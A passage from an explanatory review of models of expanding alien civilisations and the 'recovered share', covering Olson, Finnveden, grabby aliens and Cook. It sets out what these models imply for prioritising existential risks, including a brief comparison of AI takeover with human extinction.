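All these figures describe what one civilisation could reach in an otherwise empty universe. The physicist S. Jay Olson added rivals in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), which adapted equations that physicists use for bubbles forming and growing as matter changes from one state to another. In this model, civilisations appear at random places, grow as spheres at a steady speed and stop where they meet, and the first to reach a territory keeps it permanently.

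The fraction of space that is still untaken at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′), from t′ = 0 to t′ = t

t′ is the time when a civilisation starts, and f(t′) is the number of civilisations that start per unit volume per unit time. V(t′,t) is the volume that a civilisation starting at t′ would have reached by time t if no other civilisation blocked it. It comes from the same formulas as before, except that the sum for the distance stops at t instead of continuing for ever.

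Multiplying the rate by the volume and summing over all starting times gives N, the average number of spheres that cover a randomly chosen point. Because civilisations appear independently, the chance that no sphere covers the point is e^−N. If N is 1, the spheres have enough combined volume to fill all of space, but they overlap, so about 37 per cent is still untaken.

This calculation includes some civilisations that never exist because another one took their home before they could evolve, which is called preclusion. Including them does not affect g(t) if all civilisations expand at the same speed, since the sphere a precluded civilisation would have filled always stays inside the sphere of the one that precluded it. When speeds differ, a фast hypothetical sphere could grow beyond a slower real one, so Olson uses a more complicated equation.

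A simplified universe, in which space does not expand and civilisations appear at a constant rate, is easy to work out by hand. Volumes here are in Gly³, where 1 Gly³ is a cube one billion light years along each side. Let one civilisation appear per 100 Gly³ every billion years, and let each expand at half the speed of light. After T billion years, the formula becomes

N = (4π/3) × 0.01 × 0.5³ × T⁴/4 ≈ 0.0013 T⁴

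After 4 billion years, N is about 0.34 and 72 per cent of space is untaken. The untaken share falls to 18 per cent after 6 billion years and to about half of 1 per cent after 8 billion. Doubling the time multiplies N by 16, because there are more civilisations and the older ones have grown much larger. Space therefore stays mostly untaken for a long time and then fills quickly.

Olson's main example uses the same speed and roughly the same present rate, but space expands and the rate changes over time. He assumed that civilisations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which makes them extremely rare before the universe is about 7.5 billion years old. In this example, civilisations have already claimed 88 per cent of the universe, which corresponds to an N of about 2.1.

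N is proportional to the rate multiplied by the cube of the speed, so if civilisations were ten times rarer, N would be 0.21 and only 19 per cent of space would be taken today. If they appeared at the original rate but travelled half as fast, about 23 per cent would be taken. If they were a thousand times as common but a tenth as fast, they would fill space at the same pace as in the original example.

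### What a latecomer gets

Olson also calculated the average territory that a civilisation ends up with, given its starting date:

average territory = (1/g(t₀)) ∫ g(t) (dV/dt) dt, from t = t₀ to t = ∞

The term dV/dt is the rate at which the sphere would grow without rivals, and g(t) is the fraction of the new space that nobody has taken yet. Dividing by g(t₀) restricts the average to civilisations that start in untaken space, since none arise in space that is already taken.

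In the main example, a civilisation that starts today ends up with 0.31 Gly³ on average. It would have taken about 2,400 Gly³ in an empty universe, so competition cuts its territory to roughly one part in 8,000. Competition also makes the starting date matter far more, because an early civilisation has time to claim space before its rivals appear. A very early civilisation can expect several hundred times as much territory as one that starts today, whereas in an empty universe a head start of 5 billion years gave only 2.7 times as much.

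Even 0.31 Gly³ is about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, on which Bostrom based his 2003 estimate. At the average galaxy density Ord uses, 0.31 Gly³ contains about 280,000 galaxies.

Without the latecomer, however, other civilisations would fill almost all of this territory. A civilisation starting around now could eventually cover 2,400 Gly³ if nothing stopped it, and about one appears per 100 Gly³ every billion years. Any given point is therefore within the eventual reach of roughly 24 civilisations from the next billion years alone, not counting older ones. The chance that none of them would reach it is e^−24, or less than one in 10 billion. If Olson's example described the universe accurately, the recovered share of Earth's territory would be almost 100 per cent.

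Olson chose these numbers because they give convenient timescales, and he does not present the example as the most probable case. By the time the universe was 12.5 billion years old, the changes these civilisations make to their galaxies would have been visible from 99.9 per cent of space. Today, a changed galaxy would be visible from at least 99 per cent of the places they have not yet taken. We see none, so the example is unlikely unless expanding civilisations leave galaxies looking much the same.

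Faster civilisations are harder to rule out in this way, because they arrive soon after their light does. In another of Olson's examples, they expand at 0.94c and take 800 million years to make visible changes to a galaxy. They have already claimed 98.8 per cent of the universe, but signs of them are visible from only 2.5 per cent of the remaining places.

Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, worked out what astronomers might look for. He refined the appearance rate by excluding planets recently exposed to a nearby gamma-ray burst, an explosion that could cause mass extinctions, and tried speeds between 0.1c and 0.9c. In each of his 27 cases, the nearest visible territory typically covered between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sky. Finding it would probably mean studying galaxies about a billion light years away.

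All these models treat matter as evenly spread, which is reasonable only over distances above about 250 million light years. A sphere of 0.31 Gly³ has a radius of about 420 million light years, so the approximation is fairly rough for a latecomer in a crowded universe. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) acknowledges this problem for small territories, and adds that a more detailed model of galaxy evolution could change the appearance rate significantly. The overall scale of that rate is much more uncertain, because it depends on how often life evolves and how often it chooses to expand.

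### One older neighbour

An average over the whole universe gives little information about any particular civilisation's position. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a young civilisation that is about to expand when it sees an older one already expanding. Both expand at the same speed, and the older one has kept growing while its light travelled to the younger one.

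Suppose Earth's civilisation sees such a neighbour 3 billion light years away. If both travel at 0.3c, Earth's civilisation gets 55 per cent of the volume it would have had alone. At 0.8c it gets 13 per cent, and at 0.99c only 0.6 per cent, because a neighbour travelling that fast has almost arrived by the time it is seen. In absolute terms, Earth's territory is largest when the common speed is about 0.75c. Above that speed, Earth's civilisation loses more volume to the neighbour's head start than it gains by travelling faster.

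The same geometry gives the share of Earth's territory that the neighbour would take if Earth's civilisation never existed. The neighbour could not reach all of the far side. At 0.3c it would take about 55 per cent of the territory, and at 0.8c about 94 per cent. The 6 per cent left at 0.8c is about 79 Gly³, or some 70 million galaxies that would stay empty without Earth.

A second neighbour could reduce Earth's remaining unique share to zero. If two older civilisations appeared 3 billion light years away, at right angles to each other in the sky, and everyone travelled faster than about 0.76c, they would eventually block Earth's expansion in every direction. Between them, they could reach every galaxy that Earth could.

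## 2018–2019: the first estimate of what others would take in our absence

To calculate how quickly civilisations would fill the universe, Olson had to assume how often they appear, because nobody has measured it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that civilisations may be so rare that we are alone in the observable universe. A year later Lukas Finnveden, a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, started from similar uncertainty and concluded that we should act as if others will take nearly everything. His *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) also contains the first numerical estimate of the recovered share.

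### Why an empty universe would not be surprising

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor.

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how badly multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. With those guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

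If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it, and a few low draws are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

The most uncertain factor in the Drake equation is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used a median rate of once per suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This implies about a 42 per cent chance that life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in 10 billion. Their estimate of the number of civilisations in the Milky Way has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

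They then updated on several versions of the Fermi observation.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
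| No civilisation has settled our part of the Milky Way | 99.6% | 85% |

Failing to hear radio signals barely changes the odds, because searches have covered so little of the galaxy. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, if settling a galaxy is feasible.

Nearly all of this depends on the uncertainty about how life begins. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance of an empty observable universe is 32 per cent. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum re-ran the model using only the range of published guesses about how often life begins, and that chance fell to 0.004 per cent. The narrower range is hard to justify, because nobody knows how life began and the process could be extraordinarily rare.

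Finnveden's estimate hardly depends on this dispute.

### Counting copies

Sandberg and colleagues draw no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Finnveden gives more weight to worlds that contain more copies of us. SIA does the same, as does ADT for someone who cares about total value, and he prefers ADT. He traces many of his ideas to Brian Tomasik's essay *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*.

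He begins with three hypotheses about an observable universe of 10²² stars. The third column compares how many copies of us each hypothesis implies in some much larger region.

| How often civilisations appear | Average number in the observable universe | Relative number of copies of us | Chance that we would have seen nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 10¹⁰ stars | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
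| Once per 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ | Reasonably high |
| Once per 10³⁰ stars | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Almost 1 |

If all three hypotheses are equally likely initially, the middle one ends up more likely than the last because it has 10 billion times as many copies of us. The first has 10 billion times as many copies as the middle one, but it also implies a trillion civilisations in the observable universe, most of them older than ours. At least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way, and the absence of any such arrival outweighs the extra copies.

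Weighting worlds by how many copies of us they contain favours those with many civilisations, but the empty sky rules out the most crowded ones. In the middle case, no other civilisation has reached Earth yet, but Earth's probes would later meet others almost everywhere.

A commenter on the post noted that SIA and ADT can disagree about which civilisations count. For example, one theory might hold that Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has it, and another that every planet has life with a probability of one half. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes our existence twice as likely. Someone using ADT who cares about the total may favour the second, because civilisations that evolved differently could still reason as we do and make the same choice.

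### How common civilisations should be

Finnveden then replaced the three hypotheses with a continuous range. He defined f as the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies:

f = f_l × f_i × f_s

Here f_l is the fraction of these planets where life begins, f_i is the fraction of those where intelligence follows, and f_s is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that send probes to other galaxies.

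For f_l, Finnveden kept Sandberg and colleagues' standard deviation of 50 powers of ten but lowered the median from one origin of life per planet to one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. They were arguing that life may be rare and he was arguing that we should act as if it is fairly common, so each chose a median that made their own case harder to support. He let f_i range from 0.001 to 1, as they did, and f_s from 0.0001 to 1, with equal probability for each power of ten.

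To update on the Fermi observation, he needed to know how many planets could have sent visitors to us by now. He estimated how many Earth-like planets formed at each time and assumed that a civilisation takes about 4.55 billion years to appear, as ours did, give or take a billion. Then he counted the planets from which probes travelling at 0.8c could have reached the Milky Way by now. The total, N, is about 1.74 × 10¹⁶.

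If each planet independently has a chance f of producing an expanding civilisation, the chance that none of them did is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

The probability of an empty sky is about 84 per cent for f = 10⁻¹⁷, 18 per cent for 10⁻¹⁶ and 3 in 100 million for 10⁻¹⁵. The empty sky therefore rules out values much above 10⁻¹⁶ but gives almost no information about smaller ones.

The number of copies of us is proportional to f_l × f_i. It does not depend on f_s, which concerns a step that we have not yet taken. The prior is nearly level over the few powers of ten that matter, so the weight on each power of ten is roughly proportional to

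f × e^(−fN)

This expression is largest at f = 1/N, or about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Half the total weight lies below (ln 2)/N, or about 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's full calculation gives a peak of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷.

At the median, the chance that nobody would have reached us by now is about one half. Civilisations are then roughly as common as they can be without making the empty sky surprising. This also explains why the prior matters so little. Moving the median for the origin of life back up by 100 powers of ten raises the median of f only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

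Finnveden's estimate depends almost entirely on the weighting by copies. His prior and the Fermi observation alone would put more than 99 per cent of the probability on values of f below 10⁻²⁰, where Earth would almost certainly have its whole reachable universe to itself, but the weighting reduces their share to about 0.02 per cent. A person who rejects both SIA and the decision theories that imitate it has no reason to accept the estimate, and should put the recovered share close to zero if they share his prior.

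Civilisations might also be very common but almost never leave home, in which case there would be many copies and an empty sky, but no neighbours to compete with. SIA strongly favours this possibility, which Finnveden excluded by giving f_s a minimum of 0.0001. He argued that if intergalactic travel is practically impossible, nothing we do affects who gets the galaxies, so we can ignore that case when deciding what to do about them. His results therefore assume that expansion is feasible, and he does not predict that Earth will expand.

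### Simulating who arrives first

Finnveden then simulated a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, which contains about 400 billion galaxies. He represented these with about 100,000 random points, so each point stood for about 4 million galaxies. The simulation ran from the Big Bang until the universe was 60 billion years old, by which time few new planets were forming.

In each step, every point has a small chance of producing an expanding civilisation. That chance depends on f and on how many planets are then the right age. A new civilisation spreads in all directions at 0.8c, and its probes return to full speed every 300 million years. For each point, the program records when the first civilisation arrives. It leaves out any civilisation that would already have reached Earth, since we know that none has.

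Finnveden compared these times with when probes leaving Earth now would arrive. Earth gets any territory its probes reach first, and that territory counts towards the recovered share if another civilisation would have arrived later.

He ran the simulation 500 times for each value of f and took the weighted average of the results. Earth gets about 5 per cent of its reachable universe. Without Earth, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of that 5 per cent, and the other 36 per cent would have stayed empty. In the summary at the top of his post, he rounds these figures to 70 and 30 per cent. Saturation is about 98 per cent, because others take 95 per cent of the reachable universe before Earth arrives and would have taken about 3 of the remaining 5 percentage points.

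In the median case, by contrast, f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ and Earth gets only 0.5 per cent of its reachable universe. Others would eventually have taken almost all of that anyway, so Earth's expansion adds practically nothing.

The average is higher because Earth gets much more territory when civilisations are rare. An example with invented numbers gives almost the same result. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance that the universe is crowded, in which case Earth gets 3 per cent of its reachable region and others would have taken all of that 3 per cent anyway. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that the universe is nearly empty, in which case Earth gets 90 per cent and nobody else would have taken any of it. On average, Earth gets 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 90, or about 4.7 per cent of the region. The nearly empty case contributes 1.8 of those 4.7 percentage points, so the average unique share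 is 38 per cent.

The figure of 36 per cent is therefore an average over many cases in which Earth adds next to nothing and a few in which it adds an enormous amount. In a typical universe, Earth would not have a third of its territory to itself. The average is the right number for somebody who values resources in proportion to their quantity, but somebody who thinks the first few galaxies matter much more than the rest should give the rare cases less weight.

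### How firm the numbers are

Finnveden varied his assumptions to see how much the recovered share would change.

| Assumption | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| Main case | 64% |
| Probes coast after launch at 0.8c | 51% |
| Probes travel at 0.5c, and we could have seen civilisations from afar | 56% |
| Civilisations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to appear | 60% |
| Civilisations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to appear | 73% |
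| Planets form earlier and civilisations appear quickly | 49% |
| Planets form later and civilisations appear slowly | 81% |

The speed of the probes does not affect the estimate if they keep returning to full speed. As in Olson's model, travelling ten times as fast has the same effect as being a thousand times as common. Because the sky is empty, faster civilisations must be correspondingly rarer, and the two effects cancel. The same happens if planets are more common everywhere, because f then has to be smaller.

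Timing does not cancel in this way. If most civilisations appear late, few of them have had time to reach us, so the empty sky is weaker evidence about how many are coming. Weighting by copies also favours late-forming planets, since more civilisations then resemble ours and each gets more space. Finnveden calculated that the late-planet case should get 7.5 times the weight of the main case, which should get about 6 times the weight of the early-planet case. If the astronomical evidence were neutral between the three, the combined recovered share would be about 78 per cent.

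Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about what our existence implies for how easily intelligence evolves, praised the post in the comments but doubted its precision. He accepted that its estimate of how common civilisations are was right to within a few powers of ten, but said that much or most of our expected effect might still come from cases where we hardly overlap with aliens.

The 36 per cent unique share is consistent with that. If the share depends mostly on a small weight given to nearly empty universes, a modest error in that weight could change it greatly.

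Shulman also thought Finnveden should let the timing of life vary along with everything else, since our own late appearance is evidence about that timing. He found the prior for expansion too pessimistic, because it implies that only about 10 per cent of intelligent civilisations ever spread.

Finnveden agreed that the average was too low but replied that raising it barely affects f, because a higher chance of expansion means that life or intelligence must be rarer to explain the empty sky. He had little confidence in his exact distribution for f and more in his estimate of the fraction of space that aliens would occupy in our absence, which he put at "somewhere between 30 % and 95 %, or so".

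His main remaining doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible and whether life became common very suddenly, for example if gamma-ray bursts held it back almost everywhere until recently. He thought such a sudden change unlikely. But if it happened, many civilisations would be starting at about the same time as ours, and weighting by copies would favour that theory by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100.

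### What the recovered share does to the value of survival

Finnveden put his result into a short formula for the expected value of Earth's expansion:

sp(v − qa)

- s is the volume of space that Earth's civilisation would get if it expanded.
- p is the probability that life from Earth survives long enough to expand.
- v is the value of each unit of volume in the hands of Earth's civilisation.
- a is the value of each unit of volume in the hands of aliens.
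- q is the recovered share.

The formula follows from comparing two outcomes. If Earth's civilisation expands, the territory is worth sv. If it does not, others take a fraction q of the territory, which is then worth sqa. The expected value of the territory is

p × sv + (1 − p) × sqa = sqa + sp(v − qa)

The term sqa is what the territory would be worth if Earth were never going to expand, so the remaining value comes from Earth's chance of expanding.

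Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × s(v − qa), which is smaller when others would recover more of the territory and use it well. Raising v by one unit adds sp regardless of q and a, because improving Earth's civilisation affects only the territory Earth gets. Finnveden treats AI alignment mainly as a way to raise v, and work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics mainly as a way to raise p.

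With q at 0.64, the value of raising p compares as follows with its value if there were no aliens.

| Value of aliens' use of space | Value of raising p |
|---|---|
| As good as ours (a = v) | 36% |
| Half as good (a = v/2) | 68% |
| Worthless (a = 0) | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good (a = −v) | 164% |

Suppose the territory would be worth 100 if Earth's civilisation held it, and p is 50 per cent. Raising p to 60 per cent adds 10 if aliens' use of space is worthless, but only 3.6 if it is as good as ours. Making Earth's civilisation 10 per cent better adds 5 in both cases. The better investment therefore depends on how good the aliens' use of space would be.

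The formula also covers people who expect Earth's expansion to do more harm than good, so that v is negative. They could still favour expansion if it kept space from much worse aliens. With q at 0.64, the aliens would have to be more than 1.56 times as bad per unit of volume. Finnveden's figure of 1.4 corresponds to his rounded recovered share of 70 per cent.

Earth's small share of the reachable universe makes s about 20 times smaller than it would be without competitors. This reduces the value of raising p and of raising v by the same factor, so their relative value doesn't change. Finnveden also thought a factor of 20 was too small to change anyone's mind about the importance of the far future, because estimates of the far future's size differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

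### Why an expanding AI could be three times as bad as extinction

A forum thread, *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, applied the same reasoning to the question of which catastrophes to prioritise preventing. It argued that we should put more effort into preventing a rogue AI takeover than a biotechnology disaster, because the AI would probably keep the surrounding galaxies from aliens who might share some of our values.

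In a comment, Finnveden estimated that preventing the AI catastrophe is about three times as good as preventing extinction. If humanity dies out and others recover 70 per cent of the territory, 30 per cent of its value is lost. If an AI takes the territory and does nothing worthwhile with it, all its value is lost, which is 3.3 times as much. With the unrounded recovered share of 64 per cent, the ratio is 2.8.

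This assumes that aliens would use the territory as well as humanity and that the AI's use of it is exactly as good as leaving it empty. If m is the value of each unit of volume in the AI's hands, the general ratio is

(v − m)/(v − qa)

With the unrounded recovered share, the ratio falls to about 1.5 if aliens are half as good as humanity. If aliens are as good as humanity, the ratio is 2.2 when the AI creates a fifth of the value that humanity would, and 4.2 when the AI does harm equal to half the good that humanity would do.

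The ratio compares the value of preventing one catastrophe with the value of preventing another. It doesn't account for which is more likely or which is cheaper to prevent, so a donor might still do more good by funding work on pandemics.

The AI must also expand. Another participant in the thread pointed out that many AI catastrophes might not stop aliens from settling the region, and thought that nobody should be more than 90 per cent confident about what the world would look like afterwards. If there were a 75 per cent chance that the AI expanded and a 25 per cent chance that it destroyed humanity and then stopped working, the expected loss would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.84, which is 2.3 times the loss from extinction.

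### Whether the first to arrive would keep the territory

Finnveden's comment also included the condition that whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it against everyone who comes later. His simulation and Olson's models assume the same. The threefold comparison depends heavily on this condition. If stronger aliens always drove out the occupants, they would take the same 64 per cent of Earth's territory from an AI as they would have taken after human extinction. A worthless AI would then waste only the other 36 per cent, as extinction would, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 2.8. If latecomers won half of the time, the ratio would be about 1.9.

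Finnveden noted the disagreement about this. Torres had argued that civilisations would attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked, while Sandberg had suggested that a defender could threaten to destroy everything of value, which would leave an attacker nothing to gain.

In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggesting that the defender would have the advantage. Millidge imagined a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart, each fully controlled by a civilisation with the best technology that known physics allows. He considered three kinds of weapon.

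Lasers powered by all the stars in a galaxy could, without warning, deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

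Projectiles travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light could steer towards such a habitat, but the defender might have up to 250,000 years of warning and would only need to push each one slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to brake on arrival, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it".

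The distances in Finnveden's simulation are mostly much greater than 2.5 million light years, which makes an attack even harder. The defender would also usually have time to prepare. Sandberg and colleagues report that most estimates of the time needed to settle a galaxy are around 10 million years, and rival civilisations would often arrive hundreds of millions or billions of years apart. If two arrive at nearly the same time, the outcome is less certain.

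But the analysis assumes two roughly equal opponents. In Finnveden's median case Earth holds 0.5 per cent of its reachable universe, and its neighbours may hold far more. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could sustain a very wasteful war against a defender with one, although it could hardly coordinate forces spread so far apart.

Millidge's defender also wastes some energy and communicates more slowly, because it moves its industry away from the stars and scatters it among billions of drifting habitats. Territory within a rival's reach may therefore be worth less than territory that nobody else can reach, even if nobody ever attacks. Finnveden's formula leaves this out, since v is the same everywhere. It also leaves out the new borders that our expansion would create. He estimated that about 1.7 per cent of Earth's reachable universe is space that only one other civilisation would ever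 reach without us. If we expand, both civilisations will reach it.

Star systems could still change owners even if defence were strong. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that owners might trade them or give them away, though the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. An AI that cared about something other than territory might sell some of its territory to aliens, which would make its takeover less harmful than the threefold comparison implies.

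Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about weapons that no defence could stop. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Backups in other galaxies would protect a civilisation against local damage, but not against a process that keeps spreading. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger such a collapse. If someone could, it would leave latecomers no territory to conquer and would reduce the value of every galaxy within reach of a reckless civilisation, whoever had arrived there first.

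## 2020–2022: simulations of many civilisations, and why they disagree

Finnveden expected rivals because he gave more weight to worlds that contain more copies of us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) also concluded in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the universe is crowded, but they started from the date on which humanity appeared. They call expanding civilisations "grabby". In their model, these civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they take, and keep it unless another one displaces them. No new ones start inside existing territory.

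The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time, the timescale of that rise, and the speed of expansion. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four.

### Why humanity looks early

The steepness comes from an idea Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Evolution may have had to pass several *hard steps*, such as the origin of life, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable.

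If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any billion years, the chance of completing one step within T billion years is about T/1,000. The chance of completing two in the right order is about ½ × (T/1,000)², because when both happen, they are in the wrong order half the time. With n hard steps, the chance is proportional to Tⁿ. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is therefore ten times as likely to produce a civilisation if there is one hard step, and a million times as likely if there are six. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

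Earth's history can be used to estimate roughly the number of hard steps, n. On planets that complete all the hard steps in time, each step takes about equally long on average, however unlikely it was, because a planet where any step took its usual time would not finish. The time left over at the end has the same average length, so each step and the remaining time average 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total and has about 1.1 billion left. Solving 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

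About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars can support life, that life is far more likely to complete the hard steps, so nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

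### How a deadline removes the surprise

Their explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe. After that, no civilisation can arise in empty space as ours did, however long its star lasts. Humanity's arrival date is ordinary among the civilisations that arise before this deadline.

This also gives them the timescale. They treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which expanding civilisations start, whether or not humanity ever becomes one. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you could probably jump, an estimate that is just as good if you never jump.

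Hanson and colleagues estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no other civilisations in the sky. If civilisations expanded slowly, we would probably see at least one territory, and it would look much larger than the full Moon. Fast-expanding civilisations would be harder to see, as Olson's earlier models had shown. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the speed is more than half that of light, and that anything below a third is very unlikely.

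"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) estimates that expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. It also estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that a civilisation from Earth would meet its first neighbour in 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the middle half of the results for two of the paper's scenarios.

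| | n = 6, speed 0.5c | n = 12, speed 0.75c |
|---|---|---|
| Start (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3–21.2 | 13.5–16.0 |
| Wait before meeting a neighbour (billion years) | 0.5–2.2 | 0.2–0.9 |
| Share of the universe already taken at the start | 17–68% | 19–71% |

The earliest civilisations tend to get the most territory, while later ones fit into the gaps between them. A higher exponent brings the starting dates closer together, so civilisations meet sooner and each gets fewer galaxies. In the slower scenario, more than three-quarters of expanding civilisations start later than today, when the universe is 13.8 billion years old. If Earth's civilisation expanded soon, it would be one of the earlier ones and could expect more territory than most.

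Hanson and colleagues do not estimate the recovered share, and their model is poorly suited to estimating it. To simplify the mathematics, they let the scale factor grow as t^(2/3), which leaves out the acceleration of cosmic expansion. Without that acceleration, every civilisation could eventually reach every galaxy, so the unique share would be zero by assumption. The omission makes little difference if neighbours do meet within 2 billion years, but it excludes the possibility that matters most for human extinction, which is that civilisations are so rare that the acceleration separates them for ever.

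The paper also covers quiet aliens, the civilisations that never expand visibly. To expect that even one other has ever existed in the Milky Way, we would need more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every expanding one. To expect that one is active now, we would need more than 10 million, even if each lasts a million years. The same ratio gives humanity's own chance of expanding, so anyone who expects to detect neighbours in our galaxy should be very pessimistic about humanity's chance of spreading beyond it.

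### What SIA predicts without an early humanity

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, dropped the assumption that humanity's date is typical and used SIA instead. He first gave equal weight to every power of ten for the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. He then multiplied each rate's weight by the rate itself, since a higher rate means more civilisations like ours, and by the fraction of space that would still be unclaimed today.

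As in his earlier model, N is the average number of civilisations that would have reached a random point by now. After the SIA update, the probability density of N is e^−N, which has an average of 1. Finnveden's calculation gave the same result.

Light travels faster than probes, so civilisations whose light has had time to reach us could have started anywhere in a volume 1/v³ times as large as the volume from which their probes could have arrived, where v is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. On average, 1/v³ − 1 civilisations should therefore be visible but not yet here, and the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³. If probes travel at half the speed of light, the average is seven civilisations and the chance of seeing at least one is 88 per cent. At 0.8c, the average is about one and the chance is 49 per cent.

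A thorough search of the sky might still find nothing. In that case, Olson expects the following fraction of the universe to stay untaken for ever:

1,268/(1,268 + 207,986 v³)

The first number measures how much opportunity civilisations travelling at the speed of light have had so far to reach a given point, and the second measures how much they will ever have. The second is 164 times as large, so a universe that looks empty now can still fill up later. The fraction that is never taken is 86 per cent if civilisations travel at 0.1c, 4.7 per cent at 0.5c and 1.2 per cent at 0.8c.

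These are averages for the whole universe, and the unique share of Earth's territory could be much larger. In Finnveden's results, the average unique share was 36 per cent even though saturation was 98 per cent.

Olson considers the self-indication assumption (SIA) the weakest part of his argument. It narrows complete uncertainty about the appearance rate to a range of about three orders of magnitude without any new astronomical evidence, which reminded him of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment.

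Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, worked out that a person who adopts SIA should also divide the prior weight of each possible expansion speed by the cube of that speed, and the prior weight of each possible chance of expansion by that chance. This is because SIA favours worlds with plenty of room for civilisations like ours, and there is more room if few civilisations expand and those that do are slow.

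If you initially think the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c, the update raises the probability of 0.1c to 99.9 per cent. If you initially think a civilisation like ours is equally likely to have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of expanding, the update raises the probability of the lower figure to nine-tenths. Your average estimate of humanity's chance then falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

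A perfect search that found no civilisations would cancel the shift towards low speeds, because slow civilisations would have been the easiest to see. It would not change the pessimism about expansion, which would end only when humanity expanded. Olson and Ord suggest an earlier test. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, this would count against the prediction about speed, and so against the reasoning behind the pessimism about survival.

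### Eight unknowns and several ways to reason

In 2022 Tristan Cook compared the rival approaches within a single model. His report, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, treats eight quantities as uncertain:

- the number of hard steps
- their average difficulty
- the total time that easier steps take
- the chance that a planet passes "try-once" conditions, which it either meets or fails for good
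- the longest time that any planet stays habitable
- how habitable the early universe was
- the fraction of civilisations at our level that go on to expand
- the speed of expansion

Cook used three priors, which he named bullish, balanced and bearish. They differ in the expected number of hard steps. The balanced prior gives roughly even odds that fewer than one civilisation at our level would appear in a volume the size of the observable universe.

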